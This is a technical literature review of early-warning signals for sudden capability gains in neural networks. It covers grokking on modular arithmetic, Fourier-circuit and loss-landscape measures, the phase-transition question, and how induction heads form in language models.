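The evidence on false alarms is limited and mixed. Nanda and colleagues' run without weight decay is a useful control, since the network never grokked and its excluded loss stayed low, but they show only one seed. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) is more worrying. It trained simpler networks, without attention, on modular addition with so many wrong labels that they did not generalise. The input and output weights still had matching wave patterns, with each neuron's output phase (the position of its wave's peak) equal to the sum of its two input phases. An idealised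 network built from those phases scored 95.8%, while the trained networks scored 0.40%.

The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. Part of the 95.8% may come from the idealised construction, which already has the right form. But if the structure survives in networks that never generalise, treating its appearance as a warning will produce false alarms. The restricted loss might be a better warning than the phases because it measures whether the circuit gives the right answers, though that would need testing on the same networks.

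### Multiplication, polynomials and permutations

The Fourier losses are specific to one task, and a useful method should carry over to others. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97, again training on 30% of the table in most experiments. They defined two measures that can be computed directly from a weight matrix, such as the embedding, without knowing the key frequencies. For each of the $K = 48$ frequencies, let $\mu_k$ be the size of the cosine part of the matrix and $\nu_k$ the size of the sine part.

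Fourier Frequency Density (FFD) is the share of these 96 parts that exceed half the size of the largest part of their own kind:

$$\mathrm{FFD} = \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(\mathbb{1}\big[\mu_k > \tfrac12\max_i \mu_i\big] + \mathbb{1}\big[\nu_k > \tfrac12\max_j \nu_j\big]\Big)$$

If five frequencies stand out in both cosine and sine, FFD is 10/96, or about 0.10. Fourier Coefficient Ratio (FCR) measures how evenly each frequency is split between cosine and sine:

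$$\mathrm{FCR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\min\!\Big(\frac{\mu_k}{\nu_k},\,\frac{\nu_k}{\mu_k}\Big)$$

It is close to 1 when the two parts are equal and close to 0 when one dominates.

Which measure changes depends on the operation. For addition and subtraction, FFD fell in the embedding and FCR stayed high. For multiplication, FFD stayed at 1.0 because the network used all frequencies equally, but FCR fell because the network relied increasingly on cosines. Both measures fell for $ab + b$, which combines addition and multiplication. For $a^2 + ab + b^2$, which does not factorise, FFD did not change and the network failed to generalise. Tracking only FFD would therefore miss the transition in multiplication, though tracking both measures would be easy.

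Neither measure predicts grokking far in advance. In the elementary operations, FFD or FCR reached its turning point at nearly the same time as accuracy levelled off. Furuta and colleagues also found that networks could grok addition, subtraction and multiplication with a random embedding frozen throughout training, in which neither measure could change. The embedding measures therefore track one common way of learning the task, and a network can generalise without it.

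Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the Fourier algorithm itself. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, subject to a few conditions. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form one, because one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. A representation assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In the algorithm that Chughtai and colleagues describe, the network looks up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and scores each answer $c$ by

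$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(ab\,c^{-1})$$

Here $c^{-1}$ is the element that undoes $c$, and the trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when $c = ab$, because $abc^{-1}$ then changes nothing. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, so the method reduces to the Fourier algorithm.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven mathematical groups and recomputed the restricted and excluded losses using key representations instead of key frequencies. For the group of permutations of five objects, they found the same three phases, which partly overlapped. Grokking occurred during cleanup, after the restricted loss had begun to fall. The method therefore works beyond one task if someone can first work out the family of algorithms the networks use.

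The representations a network learns, and when it learns them, vary much more than the family they come from. Around epoch 250 of the main run, the network learned a representation that only separates odd shuffles from even ones. It learned one with 4 × 4 matrices around epoch 50,000. The early one narrows the answer to 60 of 120 shuffles, so it contributes little on its own. Deleting it from the finished network raised the loss only to 0.0006, while deleting the later one raised it to 7.23. Anyone who took the first representation to appear as the warning would have been almost 50,000 epochs early. Across 50 seeds, the number and choice of representations both varied. A separate run had two jumps because the network learned different representations at different times.

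The restricted loss also worked less well on some groups. On the permutation groups, it was below the ordinary test loss in the finished networks, as expected if the components it leaves out are only noise. For transformers trained on addition modulo 118, however, it averaged 0.26, against a test loss of about 0.0000002. These are averages over four seeds, so one unusual run could be responsible, but at least one network depended on components that the analysis had left out. In such a run, the restricted loss would remain fairly high even after the network had generalised.

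Researchers also disagree about which algorithm the networks use. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes two challenges. Zhong and colleagues found networks that average the positions of $a$ and $b$ on the circle instead of adding their angles. Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions that Chughtai and colleagues used, and found circuits based on cosets, which are equally sized blocks of group elements. In modular arithmetic, a coset is a set of numbers with the same remainder after division by some factor of the modulus.

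McCracken and colleagues argue that one scheme covers all these findings. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron responds to a set of answers that lie close together on its own frequency's circle, and the right answer is where the sets for several frequencies overlap. For modular addition, this dispute does little to undermine the restricted loss, since every version uses a few waves in $a$ and $b$. The dispute matters more for permutations because coset circuits and matrix multiplication could lead to different choices about what to keep and what to delete.

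In their theory, the number of frequencies a network needs is also on the order of the logarithm of the modulus. For modulus 113, their bound implies that four randomly chosen frequencies give at least an even chance that every wrong answer scores at least 10% below the right one. This is close to the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. But networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency. If every frequency is a key frequency, computing the excluded loss removes the whole solution and computing the restricted loss removes little of consequence, so the two measures can no longer separate the algorithm from memorisation in the same way.

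The learning rule also affects how many frequencies a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31 and counted how many frequencies they needed to keep 95% of their test accuracy. The average was 6.7 with ordinary gradient training and 9.3 with an alternative rule called DFC. The paper calls both sets small, but modulus 31 has only 15 distinct frequencies. A few key frequencies describe a solution less completely when it is spread across more of them. Fourier features still appear in quite different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking, periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in a model that does modular addition on images of numbers.

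### Which frequencies win, and when

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain why different runs settle on different frequencies. They studied a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23, where each neuron ends up with a single frequency. Their analysis is easiest to follow for neurons that square their input. Suppose a neuron's input weights form a wave with phase $\phi$. Its squared input then contains the product

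$$2\cos(wa+\phi)\cos(wb+\phi) = \cos(w(a+b)+2\phi) + \cos(w(a-b))$$

The first term on the right carries the sum $a + b$, shifted by $2\phi$. If the output weights are also a wave, with phase $2\phi$, multiplying the two gives

$$\cos(w(a+b)+2\phi)\cos(wc+2\phi) = \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac12\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\phi)$$

The first term is the score that the Fourier algorithm needs. The second is noise that depends on $\phi$ and cancels when many neurons of the same frequency have evenly spread phases. In the trained networks, the output phase was twice the input phase, and the phases were spread almost evenly.

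Before training, each neuron's random weights are a mixture of all the frequencies. He and colleagues show that when these weights are small, the frequencies grow independently. A frequency grows faster if it is already large and if its output phase is close to twice its input phase, so small early advantages compound until one frequency dominates the neuron. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency dominates.

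An observer could use this result to predict each neuron's likely frequency from the starting sizes and phases, before the first training step. Doing so would also remove some of the hindsight in the restricted loss. The proofs cover the early training of squaring neurons with small starting weights. The supporting experiments mostly used the full addition table as training data, and no grokking occurs in that setting. Nanda and colleagues' transformer has attention, a trainable embedding and a train-test split, so the prediction may not carry over to it. Knowing the winning frequencies would also not be enough to predict when test accuracy will jump.

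He and colleagues also studied grokking, using 75% of the table for training and a weight decay of 2. They again found three stages, but the boundaries differed from those in Nanda and colleagues' run. Training accuracy peaked by about step 1,000. The test loss then fell sharply while the weights were still growing, as the training loss strengthened each neuron's leading frequency and weight decay trimmed the others. From about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly raised test accuracy towards 100%. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) also divides the process into three stages. As He and colleagues summarise it, the network first learns with almost unchanged features, then its neurons learn features independently, and finally the neurons interact.

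The size of the weights changed differently in the two experiments. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the sum of squared weights fell throughout circuit formation and fell more sharply when the test loss dropped. In He and colleagues' network, the weights grew during the main drop in test loss. Both networks learned modular addition with Fourier features, but a forecaster who learned from the transformer to wait for shrinking weights would have missed the transition in the other network.

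## Warning signs of grokking that need no knowledge of the algorithm

Computing the restricted loss requires knowing which frequencies to keep, and Nanda and colleagues found these by taking apart a trained network. Nobody has done this for most of what neural networks learn, so several researchers have looked for warning signs in things that every training run has, such as a loss curve, gradients and hidden representations. Another is the local learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss landscape is around the current weights. In principle, these signals could work on a task that nobody understands. But they don't show what the network is about to learn, so they have to be judged by how often grokking follows them, and how soon.

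### Oscillations in the early loss curve

Grokking happens only with certain learning rates and weight decays, and finding them means training many networks for thousands of steps. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) observed that the loss curves of networks that grok tend to oscillate. To save compute, they proposed measuring the oscillation early in training to decide whether to continue each run.

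They record the training loss over the first 400 steps, filter out its slow trend, and add up the energy of what remains over all frequencies $\omega$:

$$m_0 = \int |\mathcal{F}(L)(\omega)|^2\,d\omega = \int L(t)^2\,dt$$

Here $L$ is the filtered loss and $\mathcal{F}(L)$ is its Fourier transform. The two integrals agree up to a constant, so the measure amounts to the variance of the filtered loss. A loss that swings by 0.1 around its trend has a hundred times the energy of one that swings by 0.01.

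Notsawo and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and on permutations of five objects, over a grid of learning rates and weight decays. They then compared a map of the early energy with a map of validation accuracy after 10,000 steps, and the two looked similar. The grid included settings where the network did not generalise, which many later studies lack. But they compared the maps only by eye, and give no threshold or count of right and wrong predictions. High learning rates also increased the oscillations without producing generalisation, so more oscillation does not always mean more grokking. They remark that either a positive or a negative correlation could be informative, but this doesn't help someone interpret a high reading.

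The signal also doesn't predict when grokking will happen. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), which uses the oscillation measure as a baseline for its forecasts, calls it a "whether-classifier". Notsawo and colleagues do give a timing rule, but it uses only the share $r$ of the table in the training set. For addition, they fitted the generalisation step as $1.09 \times 10^{15}\, r^{-7.73} + 1443$. The size of the constant implies that $r$ is in per cent, which gives about 5,600 steps at 30% and 1,500 at 50%.

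They used this fit to decide when to stop a run, allowing 1,000 extra steps. One of their example runs, on half the table, took about 7,000 steps to generalise, so the rule would have stopped it at about 2,500. They acknowledge that a run stopped this way might have grokked later. The same caveat applies to every "non-grokking" run in this literature, because researchers can observe only that the run did not generalise before training stopped.

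The only intervention was gradient clipping, which made the spikes in training smaller and slowed generalisation but did not prevent it. Clipping also slows training in general, so the result is weak evidence that the oscillations matter.

### Curvature and the order of gradient steps

A more developed signal comes from the shape of the loss landscape. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the current weights, take one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. Go back and take them in the opposite order. The commutator defect is the distance between the two end points, divided by the sizes of the two steps:

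$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{AB} - \theta_{BA} \rVert}{\lVert \eta g_A \rVert \, \lVert \eta g_B \rVert}$$

Suppose a network has a single weight $w = 1$, the step size is 0.1, and the gradients are $w$ on batch A and $w - 2$ on batch B. Stepping on A and then B moves the weight to 0.9 and then 1.01. Stepping on B and then A moves it to 1.1 and then 0.99. The end points differ by 0.02, and dividing by $0.1 \times 0.1$ gives a defect of 2. If the gradients were 1 and −1 at every value of the weight, both orders would end at 1 and the defect would be 0. A large defect therefore indicates curvature, and each measurement takes only four forward and backward passes.

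Xu proposes that training stays in a narrow corridor of weight space while curvature builds up at right angles to it, until the network escapes to a solution that generalises. One direction captures 68 to 83% of the variation in the attention weights over training, which supports the corridor. The evidence that the curvature is at right angles to the corridor is weaker. The difference between the two end points lies almost wholly outside the corridor, but so would a random direction, since the network has about 290,000 weights and the corridor has at most a few dozen dimensions. Xu also finds that the corridor captures 1.8 to 2.9 times as much of the difference as a random subspace of the same size does, so the curvature is slightly more aligned with the direction of training than chance would predict.

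The timing result doesn't depend on this interpretation. Xu trained small transformers on six operations modulo 97, and the models grokked four of them. The warning triggers when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early baseline. In all 12 grokking runs (four operations, three seeds each), it came 600 to 1,600 steps (1,117 on average) before test accuracy reached 90%. Those runs grokked after about 1,900 to 3,400 steps, so the lead time was a substantial part of each run.

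The other two operations, $a^2 + ab + b^2$ and $a^3 + ab$, never generalised, yet their defect also rose to 30 to 50 times its baseline. In the grokking runs it eventually rose at least 513-fold, which clearly separates the two groups. But Xu points out that their curves overlap early on, when a forecaster would need to tell them apart. The defect also rose by a similar amount in operations that normally grok when they were trained without weight decay, and these runs did not generalise. Xu concludes that the defect shows that the landscape is reorganising, but can't be used to predict which runs will generalise.

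#### Commands and brackets

In *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, Xu (2026) repeated the test on two tasks unlike modular arithmetic. For the first, Xu trained a transformer with about 1.5 million weights on 2,048 examples from SCAN, a benchmark that involves translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. For the second, Dyck, Xu trained a smaller transformer on only 50 strings of brackets to report how deeply nested each position is.

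On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, 11 of them after an alarm and one without. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs grokked, all after an alarm, though in one run the alarm came only 200 steps before grokking. This is a good record for a signal used with the same threshold on three different architectures. Other geometric signals did worse. For example, the share of weight movement along the main direction started to fall before grokking in modular arithmetic and on Dyck, but on SCAN it kept rising through the transition.

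Xu also reports that the lead time grows faster than the time to grokking, following a power law with an exponent of 1.27 for modular arithmetic, 1.18 for SCAN and 1.13 for Dyck. At the slowest learning rates, the alarm comes with 95 to 97% of the run still to go, which Xu presents as an advance warning window. But an alarm that early gives little information beyond the fact that training has begun. A tight fit between the lead time and the grokking step is also nearly guaranteed, because the lead time is the grokking step minus a small number, which makes the two nearly equal.

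The individual SCAN runs show how little the alarm says about timing:

| Learning rate | Seed | Alarm | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 42 | 1,000 | 14,500 |
| 0.0001 | 2024 | 1,000 | 7,200 |
| 0.0005 | 42 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| 0.0005 | 137 | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| 0.0005 | 2024 | 1,500 | 4,000 |

Runs with an alarm at step 1,000 grokked anywhere from 800 to 13,500 steps later. Even with the learning rate fixed, two runs with alarms at the same step grokked 12,000 steps apart. The fitted law doesn't help predict when a run will grok, because it takes the grokking step as its input. For the slowest SCAN run, which grokked at step 115,000, it gives a lead of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training.

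The length of the warning also depends on how grokking is dated. Xu's main analysis dates it by three consecutive test accuracy readings of at least 98%. A later part of the paper uses the first reading of at least 95%, which shortens the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck (learning rate 0.001) and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN (learning rate 0.0001).

Xu reports no false alarms among six control runs without weight decay. But the paper counts how many controls generalised, when it should count how many had a defect that crossed its threshold. The earlier results on modular arithmetic suggest that the defect might well have crossed it in these runs.

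#### Suppressing and boosting the signal

Xu went further than most by interfering with training. In modular arithmetic, from step 500 on, Xu removed some or all of the gradient component that pointed outside the corridor. Removing three quarters of it delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs. Partial removal with a random corridor of the same size had little effect, which suggests that the particular directions matter. Full removal with the random corridor also prevented grokking, so the full-removal result shows only that a network can't learn the task in 16 dimensions. In all 27 runs where Xu pushed the weights in the direction of the commutator, the network generalised at about the usual time.

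On the new tasks, boosting did change the outcome:

| Change during training | Grokking step on SCAN | Grokking step on Dyck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9,500 to 17,500 | about 2,900 |
| One large push that raises the defect | did not grok | about 1,500 |
| Repeated noise at right angles to the gradient | about 8,500 | about 40% sooner |
| Removing the gradient outside the learned subspace | about 28,500 | about 4,500 |
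| Penalising that part of the gradient | did not grok | delayed |

Xu describes the noise result on SCAN as a 32% speed-up over the fastest untreated seed, but that seed took 9,500 steps, so the gain is nearer 10%. The 32% fits a baseline of about 12,500 steps, as does the 2.3-fold slowdown that Xu reports for the removal experiment. A gain of 1,000 steps is small beside the spread of 8,000 between untreated seeds. The effects on Dyck are larger relative to the baseline, but untreated Dyck seeds at the same learning rate grokked between steps 2,900 and 7,500. The finding that suppression slowed grokking on all three tasks is firmer, though almost any restriction on how the weights can move would probably do the same.

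### How cleanly the classes separate

Golwala (2026), in *ILDR*, looks at the network's hidden representations. In modular arithmetic each possible answer is a class, and a network that has understood the task should place examples with the same answer close together. The inter/intra-class distance ratio (ILDR) compares the distances between classes with the spread within them:

$$\mathrm{ILDR} = \frac{\text{mean squared distance between class centres}}{\text{mean squared distance of examples from their own centre} + \varepsilon}$$

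The tiny constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If one class sits at 0 and 2 on a line and another at 3 and 5, the centres are 1 and 4, the numerator is 9 and the denominator is 1, so the ratio is 9. Halving the width of each class around the same centre raises the ratio to 36.

Golwala computes this ratio on the second-to-last layer, using up to 1,500 held-out examples so that the network can't raise it by memorising. The warning triggers when the ratio exceeds 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Golwala chose this threshold on one separate seed and kept it fixed, which is better than tuning it on the runs being tested.

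On multiplication modulo 97, the alarm came before grokking in all eight seeds, by 950 steps on average with a standard deviation of 250. Grokking here means 95% accuracy on held-out examples, and the runs reached it between steps 4,200 and 5,900. Golwala compared ILDR with two other detectors:

- The weight norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, raised its alarm after grokking in every seed, by 450 steps on average.
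- A running average of the gradient came about 2,000 steps early in three seeds and up to 6,500 steps late in the others. In the three early cases it sounded at step 3,100, the first reading after the baseline, so it may not have been detecting anything.

Golwala also logged spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a weight matrix spreads its strength over directions, but never set a threshold for it. The paper therefore did not test its criticism that spectral measures give little warning.

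The lead varied a lot between tasks, though these comparisons used one seed each. It was 400 steps for addition, 2,900 for division, and 14,800 out of 20,200 for permutations of five objects. On the permutation task, the weight norm and the gradient average also gave more than 12,000 steps of warning, so the advantage over them was only about 2,200 steps, though Golwala's discussion puts it at about 7,000. The lead vanished when the training set contained 40% or more of the table. Golwala attributes this to the two processes happening together when data are plentiful. The alarm rule is at least part of the reason, since these networks grokked at step 3,000 or 3,100, just when the rule takes its baseline.

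It's also unclear how much ILDR adds to watching the test accuracy. In five runs, Golwala recorded the test accuracy 200 steps after the alarm. It was 7% in one run, between 31 and 37% in three, and 99% in the last. Chance is about 1%, so in most of these runs the jump was already under way by then. An alarm set at 10% test accuracy, for example, might have come almost as early with much less computation (one ILDR measurement took as long as 41 training steps). Golwala did not include that baseline.

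In the same five runs, grokking followed the alarm by anywhere from 200 to 2,000 steps, so the alarm doesn't predict exactly when grokking will happen. Golwala tried changing the learning rate or the weight decay when the alarm went off. Raising either one made grokking happen slightly earlier. Cutting the weight decay to a tenth delayed it to about step 16,000 on average, and cutting the learning rate to a tenth prevented it in two of three seeds. Golwala takes this as suggestive evidence that ILDR tracks a condition for generalisation. But changing either setting affects grokking whenever it is done, and Golwala didn't compare these runs with runs where the change came at another time.

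Golwala tested no ordinary run that fails to grok, so these results can't yield a false-alarm rate.

### Runs that never grok

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) comes closer to the test these signals need. It evaluates a spectral quantity, the reconstruction residual, on fresh seeds with 5 grokking and 12 non-grokking runs, and reports both false alarms and lead times. Because the residual can also be high in runs that never grok, the alarm depends on a sustained rise relative to the run's own history. A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. With only 12 controls, a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have remained plausible even if none of them had set off the alarm.

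The comparison also needs controls trained with the same settings as the grokking runs. Xu reports that the gap between the second and third largest directions in the last ten weight updates shrank in all 12 grokking runs and in only 1 of 12 controls, which itself grokked late. But the controls had no weight decay, so the training settings alone are enough to identify them. Harder tests are $a^2 + ab + b^2$ and $a^3 + ab$, where the network didn't find a general solution even though the settings were identical to those of the grokking runs.

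Knowing the mechanism would help most in these cases. A rising excluded loss shows that a network is coming to rely on a Fourier circuit, but a thirtyfold rise in the commutator defect shows only that the loss landscape has become more curved. Failures are also easier to learn from when the mechanism is known. Furuta and colleagues, for example, could explain why one of their Fourier measures missed the transition in multiplication. Xu can only guess that the encoder settling first explains why a signal that preceded grokking on two tasks followed it on SCAN.

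So far, these measures are only modestly more general than those that require knowing the algorithm. The defect worked with the same threshold across three families of tasks, which no Fourier measure could do. But ILDR needs labelled classes, so it has no obvious counterpart for an open-ended ability in a language model, and Xu tested only networks with fewer than two million weights.

### Whether grokking is a phase transition in the physicist's sense

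If grokking were a phase transition like those in physics, researchers could apply a well-tested theory of how systems behave near one. Physicists need more than an abrupt change to call something a phase transition. Every change in a finite system is slightly rounded, so they study systems of increasing size and check whether the change keeps sharpening towards a true discontinuity or singularity, or stops sharpening and remains a smooth crossover.

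Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this procedure to modular addition. They used the modulus $p$ as the size of the system and kept the transformer fixed. They tracked the transition with the head-tail contrast $m$ of the hidden representations on held-out inputs. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the variance along the five strongest directions to the variance along all the others, and it rises when the network organises its representations around a few directions. They trained 6,500 runs, with 50 seeds for each combination of 13 prime moduli and 10 training fractions.

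As the modulus grew, the contrast rose more and more steeply over a narrow range of training fractions. Bi and colleagues then computed a ratio that physicists use to locate transitions, the Binder cumulant:

$$U_4 = 1 - \frac{\langle m^4 \rangle}{3 \langle m^2 \rangle^2}$$

The angle brackets are averages over seeds. If every seed gives the same $m$, the ratio is 2/3, and it falls as $m$ varies more between seeds. At a real transition, the curves for different sizes should cross at about the same point. They crossed near a training fraction of 0.39, and near 0.42 in a second set of runs with moduli up to 397 and more closely spaced fractions.

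In the last step, they measured how much $m$ varies between seeds. At a phase transition the peak of this variation keeps growing with size, while in a smooth crossover it levels off. Growth fitted better by 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score for comparing fits. A gap above 10 usually counts as strong. But they tested only one formula for levelling off, so other kinds of crossover remain possible. The type of transition is also unsettled. At the largest moduli the Binder cumulant became negative, which hints at a first-order transition, like boiling, where two states coexist. But coexistence would require the seeds to split into two groups, and they did not.

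The most careful support so far for describing grokking as a phase transition comes from Bi and colleagues, who varied the amount of training data and measured where each network ended up after as many as 40,000 steps. They found a sharp boundary between settings, but did not test whether the jump within a single run, which is what a forecaster cares about, is a transition in the same sense. Forecasts from the settings alone would be least reliable close to the boundary, where networks that differ only in seed end up with the most different representations. Over the sizes tested, this spread grew with the modulus.

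## Induction heads and the bump in the training loss

Most of the networks described so far learned one small task with a known rule, but induction heads form in language models trained on ordinary text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. The training loss shows a small bump when these heads form. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that they might be the main reason language models get better at predicting a text as they read more of it.

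### How two heads complete a repeated pattern

Suppose a model is given "Ada Byron wrote and Ada", with each word a single token, and must predict the next token. An attention head computes a query from the current position and a key from every position it can attend to, and gives the most weight to positions whose keys best match the query. The induction circuit needs two such heads in different layers.

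In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends at every position to the position just before it and copies that token's identity forward. After this layer, each position carries information about two tokens:

| Position | Token | Copied from the position before | Does the copy match the current token, "Ada"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada | nothing | no |
| 2 | Byron | Ada | yes |
| 3 | wrote | Byron | no |
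| 4 | and | wrote | no |
| 5 | Ada | and | no |

In the later layer, the induction head at position 5 compares its query for "Ada" with the copied information. Position 2 matches, so the head attends there, copies the token, and raises the logit for "Byron". In general, the circuit predicts B after A B … A.

A single standard layer can't do this, because the key at position 2 would be built from "Byron" alone and wouldn't include the fact that "Ada" came before. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) notes that B and the second A initially share no information. The circuit doesn't store a table of which words follow which, so it works on sequences that never occurred in the training data.

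Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this description on two-layer models in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Deleting a head raises the model's loss, and he measured how much of that increase he could undo by keeping the head but replacing its attention with an idealised version. For the previous-token head, this undid 99% of the increase. For the induction head, a simple matching rule undid about 65%, and allowing matches on two tokens in a row added another 10%. The description is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but leaves out part of what the induction head does. Circuits in trained models also tend to have redundant components. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), for example, describes a small model with two previous-token heads and two induction heads.

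### Measuring the heads and the ability

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random text, attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated and raises that token's logit. They measure the first property with a prefix-matching score. To compute it, they generate 25 random tokens, repeat them four times, and average a head's attention to the token that induction would predict. A head that always attended to the right place would score 1. Because the tokens are random, a head can't score well by using learned associations between words.

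Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. If the losses are 2.4 and 2.8, the score is −0.4. That corresponds to giving the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early in it ($e^{0.4} \approx 1.49$). The choice of positions is arbitrary, but the results looked similar when they tried others.

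The third tool, per-token loss analysis, shows how a model's predictions change during training. It records the loss on one token from each of 10,000 texts at every checkpoint, which gives a list of 10,000 numbers per checkpoint. It then uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the lists vary most, to draw training as a path in two dimensions.

### What happens in the window

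Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with one training run each, ranging from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, several things happened early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens:

- The gain from context rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there for the rest of training.
- Induction heads appeared, as the prefix-matching scores of some heads climbed abruptly.
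- The loss fell more steeply for a while, which produced the bump. It is the only place where the curve does not flatten steadily.
- The path drawn from the per-token losses turned sharply.

For the largest models, this window is 1 to 2% of the way through training. Elsewhere, the paper dates the change to 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models, so the window is not entirely fixed. One-layer models had no induction heads and no bump, and they gained little from context.

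The model's behaviour changed as one would expect from a copying circuit. On a passage from *Harry Potter*, it got better at finishing "Dursleys" when the name came up again, and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

A scheduled change in the training settings seems unlikely to explain the bump. In the small models, the learning rate was still ramping up during the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the window, but the one-layer models followed the same schedule and had no bump. Weight decay changed only later, at about 5 billion tokens.

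It is also odd that the gain from context settles at about 0.4 in models of very different sizes. Large models predict better at every position, but nearly all their advantage over small ones arises early in the text, much of it in the first ten tokens. A constant gain from context therefore doesn't show that the same mechanism produces it throughout training, as Olsson and colleagues acknowledge.

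### From coincidence to cause

Olsson and colleagues make six arguments that induction heads account for most in-context learning, and grade each one by model type. These are their grades for the three that rest on measurements across many models:

| Argument | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and ability appear together | medium, correlational | medium, correlational | medium, correlational |
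| Changing the architecture moves both | medium, interventional | medium, interventional | weak, interventional |
| Removing the heads removes the ability | strong, causal | medium, causal | not tested |

The other three arguments rely on examples of heads that do more than copy, the known mechanism in small models, and extrapolation from small models to large ones. Overall, the paper rates the evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, and medium and correlational for large ones.

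The coincidence is striking because it recurs across models. But the large models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints each, spaced at doublings of the step count, so events far apart in training could look simultaneous. A common cause is also possible. A model may learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning.

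For the second argument, they changed the architecture so that one layer would be enough. In the "smeared key" models, each head can blend the key of a position with the key of the position before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

The model learns $\alpha$, and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0, the key at "Byron" is the key of "Ada", and the induction head no longer needs a previous-token head. One-layer models with this change went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier than normal.

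The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than removing a head from a finished model because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it intervenes on how the circuit forms. Smeared keys make any use of the preceding token easier, though, so the change isn't perfectly targeted. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence weak for large models because the change makes a bigger difference in small ones, and because other mechanisms may also matter in large ones. They report smeared-key results only for models with one and two layers.

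For the third argument, they ran more than 50,000 ablations, deleting one head at a time from each checkpoint of the small models. In the attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. In models with MLP layers, deleting a head can also disturb the neurons that receive its output, so the effect is harder to interpret. They did not ablate the large models because the compute required grows as the 1.33 power of model size, so a model ten times as large needs about 21 times as much.

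One weakness of the in-context learning score is that deleting most of the other heads raised it, apparently because the damaged model was worse at ordinary prediction and so had more to gain from context. The ablations shown also kept the later heads' attention patterns fixed, which hides a previous-token head's main contribution, directing the induction head's attention.

Results from other models are less uniform. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) deleted the top induction head in small open models and measured how much this impaired copying, compared with deleting 24 random heads. The effect stood out in one OPT model and two Pythia models (Pythia is a family of open models with public checkpoints), but was weak or insignificant in the GPT-2 models. Deleting the MLP block in the same layer impaired copying as much or more.

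Deleting one head is a weak test if other heads can do the same job. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) deleted all the induction heads at once and had the models predict synthetic token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then performed at chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model performed much worse than before. Deleting the same number of other heads had little effect.

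### A detector with no lead time

The bump is a good way to detect induction heads as they form, but it appears too late to predict them. It is visible in the loss curve without any knowledge of circuits, and in the 34 models it marked a specific internal change. The prefix-matching score requires more knowledge of the mechanism and is no better for prediction, since it jumps in the same window. Olsson and colleagues also located the window from the slope of the in-context learning score, but they could do so only after the change was over.

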